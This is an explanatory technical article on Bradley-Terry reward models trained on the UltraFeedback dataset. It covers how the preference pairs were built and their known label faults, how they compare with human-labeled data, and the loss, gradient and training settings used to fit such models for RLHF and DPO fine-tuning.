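# Bradley-Terry reward models trained on UltraFeedback, and their use as graders in preference fine-tuning

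## What a reward model is and where it is used in fine-tuning

A reward model is a language model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score instead of text. Better responses should get higher scores. Developers use the scores mostly to fine-tune other language models, for instance to make a chatbot more helpful or its summaries more faithful. The most common kind, the Bradley-Terry reward model, is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published a method for turning the results of paired comparisons into a score for each item. Many open projects have trained on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023.

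The following example shows what a reward model has to learn. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a Reddit post from a 20-year-old man about to go on his first date. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and he has no idea what to do there. Two language models summarized the post. One summary mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. The other leaves out the girl but adds that this is his first date, that it is tomorrow, that he is cycling there and that he is nervous. Suppose a labeler picks the second summary. The record of that judgment is a *preference pair*, a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

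From many such records (the project collected 64,832 comparisons), the reward model has to learn to score new summaries of new posts, which no labeler has seen. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. The labeler may have cared about the nerves, or may have preferred the second summary because it was longer. Length did matter in that project. The fine-tuned models had learned to write longer summaries, and when the researchers corrected for this, people's preference for the models' summaries over human-written ones fell by about five percentage points. A reward model fitted to labels like these will tend to learn the preference for length along with the labelers' other preferences.

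### Why labelers compare, and why a model takes over from them

The usual reason for asking people for comparisons instead of scores is consistency. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's judgments of short video clips, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. It is also easier for a labeler to compare behaviors than to demonstrate them. The team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour, without anyone having to work out how to move its joints.

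It is less clear whether comparisons also make better training data for the reward model. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues got much better results by predicting comparisons than by predicting true numerical rewards, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons also discard information because they don't record how much better the preferred option was.

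The labels are noisy too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, although OpenAI had screened and trained them.

The same project shows why people can't do all the grading. During the last stage of training, InstructGPT produced about 256,000 responses. Scoring them at one minute each would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Training also went in batches of 512, and each batch changed the model that produced the next one, so training would have had to pause about 500 times for labelers to grade the responses. A reward model avoids these pauses. It can also score a single response without comparing it to another, although it learned only from comparisons.

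A *grader* is any model whose scores or choices supply the training signal for another model. A grader can be, for example, a reward model or a language model that writes its verdict as text.

### The pipeline

The model being fine-tuned is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, and here each action is a whole response. The standard pipeline runs as follows, with InstructGPT's numbers for scale.

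1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers start from a model that has only learned to continue text and train it to imitate good answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by its contractors. The result is the starting point for the policy, and often for the reward model as well.
2. **Preference pairs.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so one reading session produces a lot of data.
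3. **Reward model.** Developers replace the part of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, then train it until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry assumption supplies the loss: the probability of preferring one response is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards.
4. **Policy training.** The policy answers fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them, used repeatedly), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

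Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's responses and repeat the process. The whole procedure is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes the same stages, but includes the collection of pairs in reward modeling.

Preference fine-tuning is now used alongside more kinds of training than before. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, Lambert (2025) treats it as one of three parts of modern post-training, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The checkable tasks need no reward model because a program can verify the result. Reward models remain useful where no such program exists, which covers most of what people mean by a helpful or well-written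 answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, got most of its reinforcement learning from checkable problems, but its last stage also used reward models for general preferences.

### The objective

Policy training needs a limit on how far the policy can move, because a reward model is reliable only on responses that resemble those it learned from, and an algorithm that pushes hard for high scores will move the policy away from them. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the learned reward sometimes captured only part of the game, so the player learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys.

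The standard brake is a *KL penalty*, a cost on how far the policy's output distribution moves from that of its starting model. With the penalty included, policy training solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, and $y$ is a response generated by the policy $\pi_\theta$, whose weights $\theta$ are adjusted in training. The reward model's score is $r(x,y)$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the supervised model from which the policy started. The fraction is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and responses, and the average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,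 which is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference to increase its reward.

OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 for InstructGPT. Suppose training has made each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 200-token response 10% more likely than under the reference. The whole response is then about 190 million times more likely, and the penalty is 0.02 times the logarithm of that number, or about 0.38. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.38 in reward corresponds to winning about 59% of comparisons. So the penalty allows large changes to the policy, provided they raise the reward by more than the penalty.

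Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from producing text too unlike the reward model's training data, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. *Back to Basics* (2024) adds that the policy's text loses coherence without the penalty.

The danger depends partly on which models generated the reward model's training responses. Responses are *on-policy* if the policy being trained generated them and *off-policy* if other models did. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons covered responses from its own supervised models, which were closely related to the final policy. UltraFeedback's responses came from 17 models, so they are off-policy for almost any policy that a developer trains today.

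### Two routes from pairs to a better model

Some methods use the reward model to score responses. In the simplest, *best-of-n*, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't train the policy, but every answer requires n generations. Developers can also collect the highest-scoring responses and fine-tune the policy to imitate them. This is usually called rejection sampling, and Lambert describes it as the most basic RLHF technique.

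*Policy gradient* methods use the scores more fully, making sampled responses with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. The best known is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT.

The other route solves the same penalized problem without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with a loss that widens the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses and holds the policy near its reference. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that DPO avoids training a reward model, generating responses during training, which is slow, and using the extra network that PPO needs to estimate expected reward. However, DPO in this form learns only from a fixed set of responses, typically off-policy ones.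 When the team ran both methods on the same five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, a small gain given how much complexity it adds.

Developers can also combine the two routes. They can sample several responses to each prompt from the policy, score them with a reward model, label the highest-scoring one as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected, and run DPO on the resulting pairs. This makes the pairs on-policy and needs no new human labels. Although the DPO loss doesn't use a reward model, projects that use DPO often do, because someone or something has to decide which response in each pair is better, and a reward model can do this inexpensively.

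### Whose preferences

Ivison and colleagues distinguish three sources of preference labels: human annotators, other language models, and votes on public web posts. They use the term learning from preference feedback instead of RLHF because the labels do not have to come from people.

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts with four responses each and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rate every response. They used GPT-4 because human labels were too slow and expensive for open projects, whose datasets had stayed small or narrow. GPT-4 gave each response numerical scores, and developers derive preference pairs from those scores instead of collecting comparisons directly, as is usual.

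A reward model fitted to UltraFeedback therefore learns to predict which responses GPT-4 would prefer. Where GPT-4's preferences differ from people's, the reward model inherits the difference, and testing it on more GPT-4 labels can't reveal this. For this reason, Cui and colleagues tested their reward models on four datasets with human labels.

AI labels have been a reasonable substitute for human labels in practice. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 preference datasets. UltraFeedback gave the best average across their benchmarks, ahead of every human-labeled set, including one over twice as large. Lambert judged it arguably still the best dataset for open preference tuning about a year after the first successful DPO models, which would be late 2024.

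### What makes a grader good

The most direct measure is *ranking accuracy*: the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred response the highest score. With two responses, guessing gets 50%. Ouyang and colleagues report that reward models predicted labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy when they had trained on data from those labelers, and 69.6% when they had not. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with each other.

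Developers usually use a grader to train a better policy, and the quality of that policy has to be measured separately from ranking accuracy, with a full training run. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that high accuracy on familiar data may not carry over to policy quality. Ivison and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a larger mixture of datasets. The mixture raised the score on RewardBench, a public test of ranking, from 61.0 to 79.8. However, the policy trained with the higher-scoring grader averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 of the policy trained with the UltraFeedback grader.

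Running the grader also adds to the cost of fine-tuning, because it has to score every response the policy generates in training. OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for all its InstructGPT policies, including the one with 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have ranked responses better, but training at that size was less stable and using the model would have required much more compute.

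## How UltraFeedback was built and what its labels measure

Developers have turned UltraFeedback's ratings into preference pairs in different ways, so what a reward model learns from the dataset depends on how the pairs were made as well as on GPT-4's ratings.

### Prompts and responses

Cui and colleagues wanted prompts that would test whether a model follows instructions, gives useful information, tells the truth and admits what it doesn't know. They took the 63,967 prompts from six public collections. Ivison and colleagues later split the dataset by source:

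| Source | What it contains | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Standard language tasks, such as translation | 20,939 |
| ShareGPT | Conversations that users had with ChatGPT | 19,948 |
| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that a language model rewrote to make them harder | 10,000 |
| UltraChat | Conversations written by language models | 9,929 |
| FalseQA | Questions with a false premise | 2,339 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | 811 |

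The prompts in UltraFeedback vary a lot. One is a request to translate from Oriya into Tamil, and another is an instruction to answer questions as Shrek. All the conversations have a single turn. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add prompts about safety, so a reward model can learn little from the dataset about when a chatbot should refuse.

Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard to weak open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. It also included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models from one family tend to write in a similar style. If all the responses in that style were good, a reward model could score well in training by recognizing the style. Mixing sizes puts good and bad responses in the same style, which makes this shortcut less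 useful.

To vary the responses further, Cui and colleagues put a principle in the system prompt (a hidden instruction that comes before the user's message). They wrote one principle for each kind of behavior they wanted and had GPT-4 write ten more like it. One principle was to use words like "probably" when unsure, and another was to end the response with a percentage for the model's confidence. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the dataset with newer models and left out the confidence percentages, because a judge might mark a response down for expressing doubt.

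### GPT-4's ratings

GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means that the response's confidence matches its correctness. To make the ratings consistent, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate one aspect at a time, using a written description of each score. For instruction-following, 1 means the response is irrelevant, 3 means it complies in part, and 5 means it meets every requirement. GPT-4 also saw all four responses in the same request, so that it could apply one standard to them, and had to give a reason for each rating.

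GPT-4, acting as a teacher, also critiqued each response in a separate request and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Each response has five numbers, four aspect ratings and an overall score. The overall score is probably less reliable, because GPT-4 gave it without seeing the other three responses and was told only that 1 was the worst score and 10 the best. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the aspect ratings and another on the overall scores. The two did about equally well on three sets of human labels, but the model trained on overall scores was about three points less accurate on the fourth.

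The average ratings mostly follow the models' known abilities. Cui and colleagues report that GPT-4's responses had the highest average, 4.50, and those of Falcon-40B and Pythia-12B had the lowest, 2.60. GPT-4 was also the judge, so it may have favored its own responses, but GPT-3.5's average was only 0.015 points lower.

### From scores to pairs

The most widely used pairs come from the team behind Zephyr, an open chatbot from 2023. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the team labeled the response with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Developers call this binarizing the data. The resulting dataset has about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

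Cui and colleagues print an example in which a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4's ratings for instruction-following were:

| Model | Response | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | Two sentences: morning or afternoon, and ask a professional | 3 |
| GPT-4 | Two short paragraphs: with a meal containing fat, perhaps in the morning | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | A numbered list of four guidelines, with warnings | 5 |
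| UltraLM-13B | Three paragraphs on timing, sunlight and dosage | 5 |

GPT-4 marked its own response down for lack of detail. Suppose the scores used for binarizing followed the same pattern. Llama's and UltraLM's responses would tie for first place, and something arbitrary, such as their order in the file, would decide which one is chosen. If Llama's is chosen, the rejected response is equally likely to be Falcon's, GPT-4's or UltraLM's. Depending on which is rejected, the score gap is two points, one point or zero, but the records all have the same form, and the standard Bradley-Terry loss treats them alike. If UltraLM's response is rejected, the reward model is trained to prefer Llama's even though GPT-4 scored the two equally.

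Binarizing also throws away two of the four responses to each prompt. Four responses make six possible pairs, so the dataset could yield about 384,000 pairs, and the binarized version keeps about a sixth of them. Cui and colleagues trained their own reward model, UltraRM, on 340,025 pairs, or 89% of the possible ones (the rest were probably ties), and included the size of each pair's score gap in the loss.

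Averaging the aspect ratings loses information too. A response with a 2 for truthfulness and a 5 for each of the other three aspects averages 4.25, so it beats a response with a 4 on every aspect. Whether it should win depends on how much one cares about truthfulness. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that when helpfulness and safety conflict, a single verdict favors one of them and the pair doesn't record the conflict.

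### Faults and cleaned releases

Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, found an error in the overall scores. Its staff sorted the binarized data by rating and noticed that some of the top-rated responses were bad. GPT-4 had written highly negative critiques of these responses, but their overall score in the dataset was 10 out of 10. Argilla reported the bug and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples.

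Argilla then made new pairs from the average of the four aspect ratings, still picking the rejected response at random but excluding ties. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, this changed the chosen response for about 30,000 of 63,000 prompts. The error can explain only a small part of these changes. For most of these prompts, GPT-4's two scoring methods gave different responses the top score, probably because several responses were close. The "chosen" label is therefore often weak evidence of quality.

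The practical effect was smaller than one would expect from the number of changed pairs. Argilla trained Notus, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the new pairs. Notus beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. On a broader set of tests, Ivison and colleagues got an average of 61.0 with aspect ratings and 60.3 with overall scores.

UltraFeedback's overlap with TruthfulQA can make a trained model look better than it is, though it doesn't make any label wrong. Cui and colleagues removed the 48 prompts they found that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with any of three test sets. They didn't check other tests, and they had deliberately included TruthfulQA as a source of prompts. Many developers use TruthfulQA as a test, however, and nearly all of its 817 questions are in UltraFeedback. Lambert warned in *UltraFeedback contamination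 with TruthfulQA* that the scores of Zephyr and similar models were probably inflated. He posted the warning as natolambert on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo, another user of the site, points to two cleaned versions, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one from Argilla. Ivison and colleagues trained on an Argilla release without the TruthfulQA prompts, and their model's truthfulness score still rose from 56.6 to 69.3. When they trained on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone, the score fell slightly, to 55.7. The overlap therefore doesn't explain why UltraFeedback improved truthfulness in their experiments. A cleaned version is still safer, because the overlap might have a larger effect in longer training runs.

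Other mislabeled examples are harder to find because nobody has read all the data. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose an automatic check that scores each prompt's four responses by a second method, such as similarity to an answer from GPT-4o, and flags prompts where these scores match the original ratings poorly.

### Agreement with people

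To find out how well GPT-4's judgments match people's, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses. For each pair, the students could prefer either response or call a tie, so random answers would agree 33% of the time. This makes the agreement rates lower than they would be with two options.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a single annotator (average) | 59.7% |
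| GPT-4 with the majority of the three annotators | 68.6% |
| One annotator with another | 54.7% to 58.1% |

GPT-4 agreed with each student slightly more often than the students agreed with one another (about 56% on average). It agreed with the students' majority vote even more often, as we would expect if much of the disagreement came from individual students' tastes and mistakes, which a vote partly cancels out. By this measure, replacing one of the students with GPT-4 would not have made the labels less consistent.

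However, only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback. The rest came from the test sets of AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and Cui and colleagues report only the combined figures. A separate figure for the 100 UltraFeedback pairs would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Three students are also a narrow sample of human preferences.

GPT-4 was a less reliable judge of reasoning tasks than the averages suggest. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with the students' on responses from their own fine-tuned model and its competitors. The two mostly agreed on writing and question answering. On code, math and logic, GPT-4 declared fewer ties and more losses for the fine-tuned model than the students did. An expert then worked out the correct answers, and the resulting wins, ties and losses closely matched the students' verdicts. Although this tested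 GPT-4 as a judge of finished models, it gives some reason to trust its UltraFeedback ratings less on reasoning prompts too.

### Comparison with human-labeled datasets

Agreement with people doesn't settle how useful the labels are for training. In their DPO comparison of 14 datasets, Ivison and colleagues tested this more directly. They counted UltraFeedback twice, once for each way of scoring, and averaged the results over six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. Some of the results were:

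| Training data | Source of labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | | | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 version | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
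| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspect ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

UltraFeedback beat HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labeled set of conversations, by 2.9 points. So a dataset with AI labels can be better for training than the best human-labeled datasets available at the time. The result doesn't show that GPT-4's labels are better than people's, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. By Cui and colleagues' count, the average response has 95 tokens in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and 305 in UltraFeedback.

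The two AlpacaFarm sets are closer to a fair comparison because they come from the same project. The GPT-4 version was only 0.7 points ahead, and it had twice as many pairs. Neither set changed the starting model much, so we couldn't see a large difference between them in either direction.

The tests may also favor GPT-4's labels. UltraFeedback's largest lead over HH-RLHF was in instruction-following (52.8 against 45.4). That category includes two versions of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, so a model that has learned GPT-4's preferences has an advantage. This doesn't explain the whole gap, since UltraFeedback would still lead by about two points without that category. HH-RLHF was slightly better on safety.

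If the source of the labels doesn't fully explain the result, something else about UltraFeedback must help. Ivison and colleagues point to the separate ratings for each aspect. HelpSteer also has them, but from people, and it matched HH-RLHF with about one-seventeenth as many pairs. The variety of prompts seems to matter too. When the team trained on one source of prompts at a time, every source except TruthfulQA was the best of the six in at least one category, but none matched the full dataset's average. (The subsets were also smaller, which makes this evidence weaker.)

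The quality of the responses seems to matter less. The team built three sets of 10,000 pairs, with responses from the strongest, middle and weakest models in the pool, and the averages were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. This is a little surprising, because *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* describes training on UltraFeedback as distillation, in which a weaker model learns from stronger ones. If this is distillation, the policy seems to learn more from GPT-4's choices between responses than from the strength of the models that wrote them.

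### Choosing different pairs from the same prompts

By 2026, the responses in UltraFeedback were much worse than what current models could write. Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts and collected new responses from 30 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used Qwen 3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, to rate each response from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects.

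The team also found a way to avoid ties. When the judge wrote whole-number ratings, it gave so many 5s that 14.7% of pairs tied even after averaging over the aspects. The team instead averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A response with a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4 would get 4.6. This removed the ties, but letting the judge reason before rating brought many of them back, because it then put all its probability on one digit.

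The main experiment compared rules for choosing which two of the 30 responses to pair. For each rule, the team trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a Bradley-Terry reward model, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They tested the policy on math, instruction-following, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model averaged 50.6. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, where the starting score was 29.0. The table gives the gains in points, along with the judge's average scores for the chosen and rejected responses.

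| How the pairs were chosen | Policy gain | Reward model gain | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 3.7 | 29.5 | | |
| UltraFeedback's rule, new responses | 3.6 | 28.7 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| Two random responses | 4.6 | 27.8 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
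| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 13.7 | 10.0 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

New pairs made by the original pairing rule gave almost the same results as the original pairs. Newer models and a different judge didn't improve the results when the pairing rule stayed the same.

Pairing the best response with the worst tripled the policy's gain, but the judge has to rate all 30 responses to find them. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the team's own methods, need only two ratings per prompt. They use a small reward model to predict a range of likely scores for each response, then use these ranges to pick one response that is probably very good and one that is probably very bad. The policy did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones. DTS, an older method, looks for the best responses and so ends up pairing two strong ones, which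 differ too little for the policy to learn much from them.

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, the average gain is 4.0 points for the original pairs, 8.3 for DRTS and 7.7 for the two Qwen models. The gain from the better rules is then about twice that of the original pairs, down from more than three times.

Lee and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about gaps. They selected prompts instead of pairs and kept the original responses. In most of their tests, the worst training data came from the third of prompts whose four responses differed most in quality. Prompts with consistently good responses did much better. With Llama 3 8B and DPO, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 17.7% after training on these prompts, 8.6% after training on the high-variance prompts and 18.2% after training on the full dataset. Results with Mistral 7B were less clear. The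 conclusions may differ because the high-variance prompts had weaker chosen responses, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB widen the gap while keeping the chosen response strong.

The pairs from two Qwen models produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. This method, which other researchers had proposed earlier, needs no judge. It always marks the response from the 32-billion-parameter model as chosen and the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected. DPO can work well with such pairs because each one makes the policy more likely to write like the larger model and less likely to write like the smaller one, which is usually an improvement. The policy doesn't need to score responses from any other model.

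A reward model does have to judge them, and the two Qwen models give it too little variety to learn from. It can fit these pairs just by recognizing which model wrote each response, and quirks of style may be enough for that. Those quirks are of little use on RewardBench 2, where other models wrote the responses. Cui and colleagues mixed model families and sizes to try to prevent this shortcut. Melikidze and colleagues also blame the lack of diversity, and the results for the random pairs support this explanation. Those pairs produced a much better reward model than the Qwen pairs, even though their gaps were smaller. Even for policies, the Qwen pairs did much worse when the team replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two related training methods.

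It is less certain that any of the new rules improves on the original pairs for reward models. DeltaUCB is 4.4 points ahead of them in the table. Across five random seeds, however, the average gain was 28.2 points for DeltaUCB, 27.7 for DRTS and 29.8 for the original pairs. Policies still benefited from the new rules across repeated runs, with average gains of 10.1 points for DeltaUCB and 11.4 for DRTS, compared with 3.5 for the original pairs. Developers running DPO therefore have good reason to choose pairs with large gaps, but the original UltraFeedback pairs were about as good for training a Bradley-Terry reward model.

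## How a Bradley-Terry reward model is fitted to preference pairs

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to estimate the strength of tournament players from their game results, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in their 1952 paper. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces its use since then in sports, psychology and the study of voting.

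In the original form, each player $i$ has a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and beats player $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. A player with strength 3 therefore wins three games out of four against a player with strength 1. Taking logarithms, $u_i=\ln\gamma_i$, turns the ratio into a difference: the probability becomes $\sigma(u_i-u_j)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. In a reward model the responses are the players and the reward is the logarithm of the strength. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$,

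$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A preference dataset has far fewer comparisons per response than a tournament has games per player. A response usually appears in only one comparison, and the responses that the reward model will later score appear in none. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. The Arena had ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million votes, and because each vote involves two models, this came to over 26,000 votes per model on average.

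Developers therefore fit a function that computes the score from the text, rather than estimating a separate number for each response, so that data about one response helps to score others. Statisticians had a simple version by 1973, in which a player's score is a weighted sum of the player's features and the weights are fitted by ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two players' features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a language model.

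### The loss and its gradient

Fitting means finding the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice developers minimize the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(d)\big],\qquad d=r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)$$

The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

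Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, which raises the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's. The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ is the probability the model currently gives to the rejected response being preferred, and it scales the pair's contribution to the gradient.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The lead is 0.8, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.69. The loss is $-\ln 0.69=0.37$, and the gradient weight is 0.31. Other leads give:

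| Lead of the chosen response | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A pair that the model gets confidently wrong has about 20 times the weight of one it gets confidently right. This large weight is useful when the label is correct, but when an easy pair is mislabeled, it pushes the model away from a correct judgment.

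The network turns each response into a long vector of numbers, from which the last layer computes the score. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the update depends on both the weight and the distance between the two responses' vectors. In the last layer, the size of the gradient is exactly the weight multiplied by this distance. For the rest of the network, the distance gives an upper bound on the gradient's size, and measured gradients also grew with distance.

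Two responses can look alike but differ in one decisive place, such as two programs that are identical except for one bug. These are close together, so the pair produces a small update even if the model has ranked them wrongly. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart and produce a large update. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs were the closest together and had the smallest gradients.

Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two responses, measured relative to a running average. It improved reward models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, with a gain of over 5% in RewardBench's reasoning category. Xie and colleagues point out that close pairs are valuable in a well-curated dataset. In binarized UltraFeedback, however, some close pairs are near-ties that GPT-4 could have scored either way, so giving them more weight might also amplify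 noise.

### The network and a typical recipe

A language model ends with a matrix that turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace this matrix with a single column of weights, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 4,096 new weights replace about 525 million. Training then adjusts the new weights and, usually, the rest of the network.

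The model computes the reward from the vector at the last token of the response. Each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole prompt and response. During training, the same network scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and only the loss combines the two scores. The trained model can therefore score a single response.

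Cui and colleagues started UltraRM from Llama 2 13B and copied the loss and training settings from Meta's Llama 2 project. A more recent example, *Reward Model Training* in the documentation of the EasyDeL training library, gives settings for fitting Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to binarized UltraFeedback. It is a demonstration on 5% of the data, about 3,000 pairs, so its settings are a starting point rather than a tuned recipe.

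Two research teams searched for good training settings, though they used the human-labelled dataset HelpSteer2-Preference rather than UltraFeedback. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters.

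| Setting | EasyDeL's example | Wang and colleagues | Ahrabian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 40 chat models |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, falling by half | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 0.0000005 to 0.000005 |
| Pairs per update | 16 | 128 | 64 |
| Length limit in tokens | 2,048 | | |

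The learning rates are similar, but the number of epochs varies. At 64 pairs per update, one epoch of binarized UltraFeedback is only about 950 updates.

The length limit covers the prompt and response together, which average about 490 tokens in UltraFeedback, so most examples fit within 2,048 tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the default limit in its widely used training library, TRL, was 1,024 tokens in 2025. The library drops examples that exceed the limit, so a low limit removes the longest responses from training.

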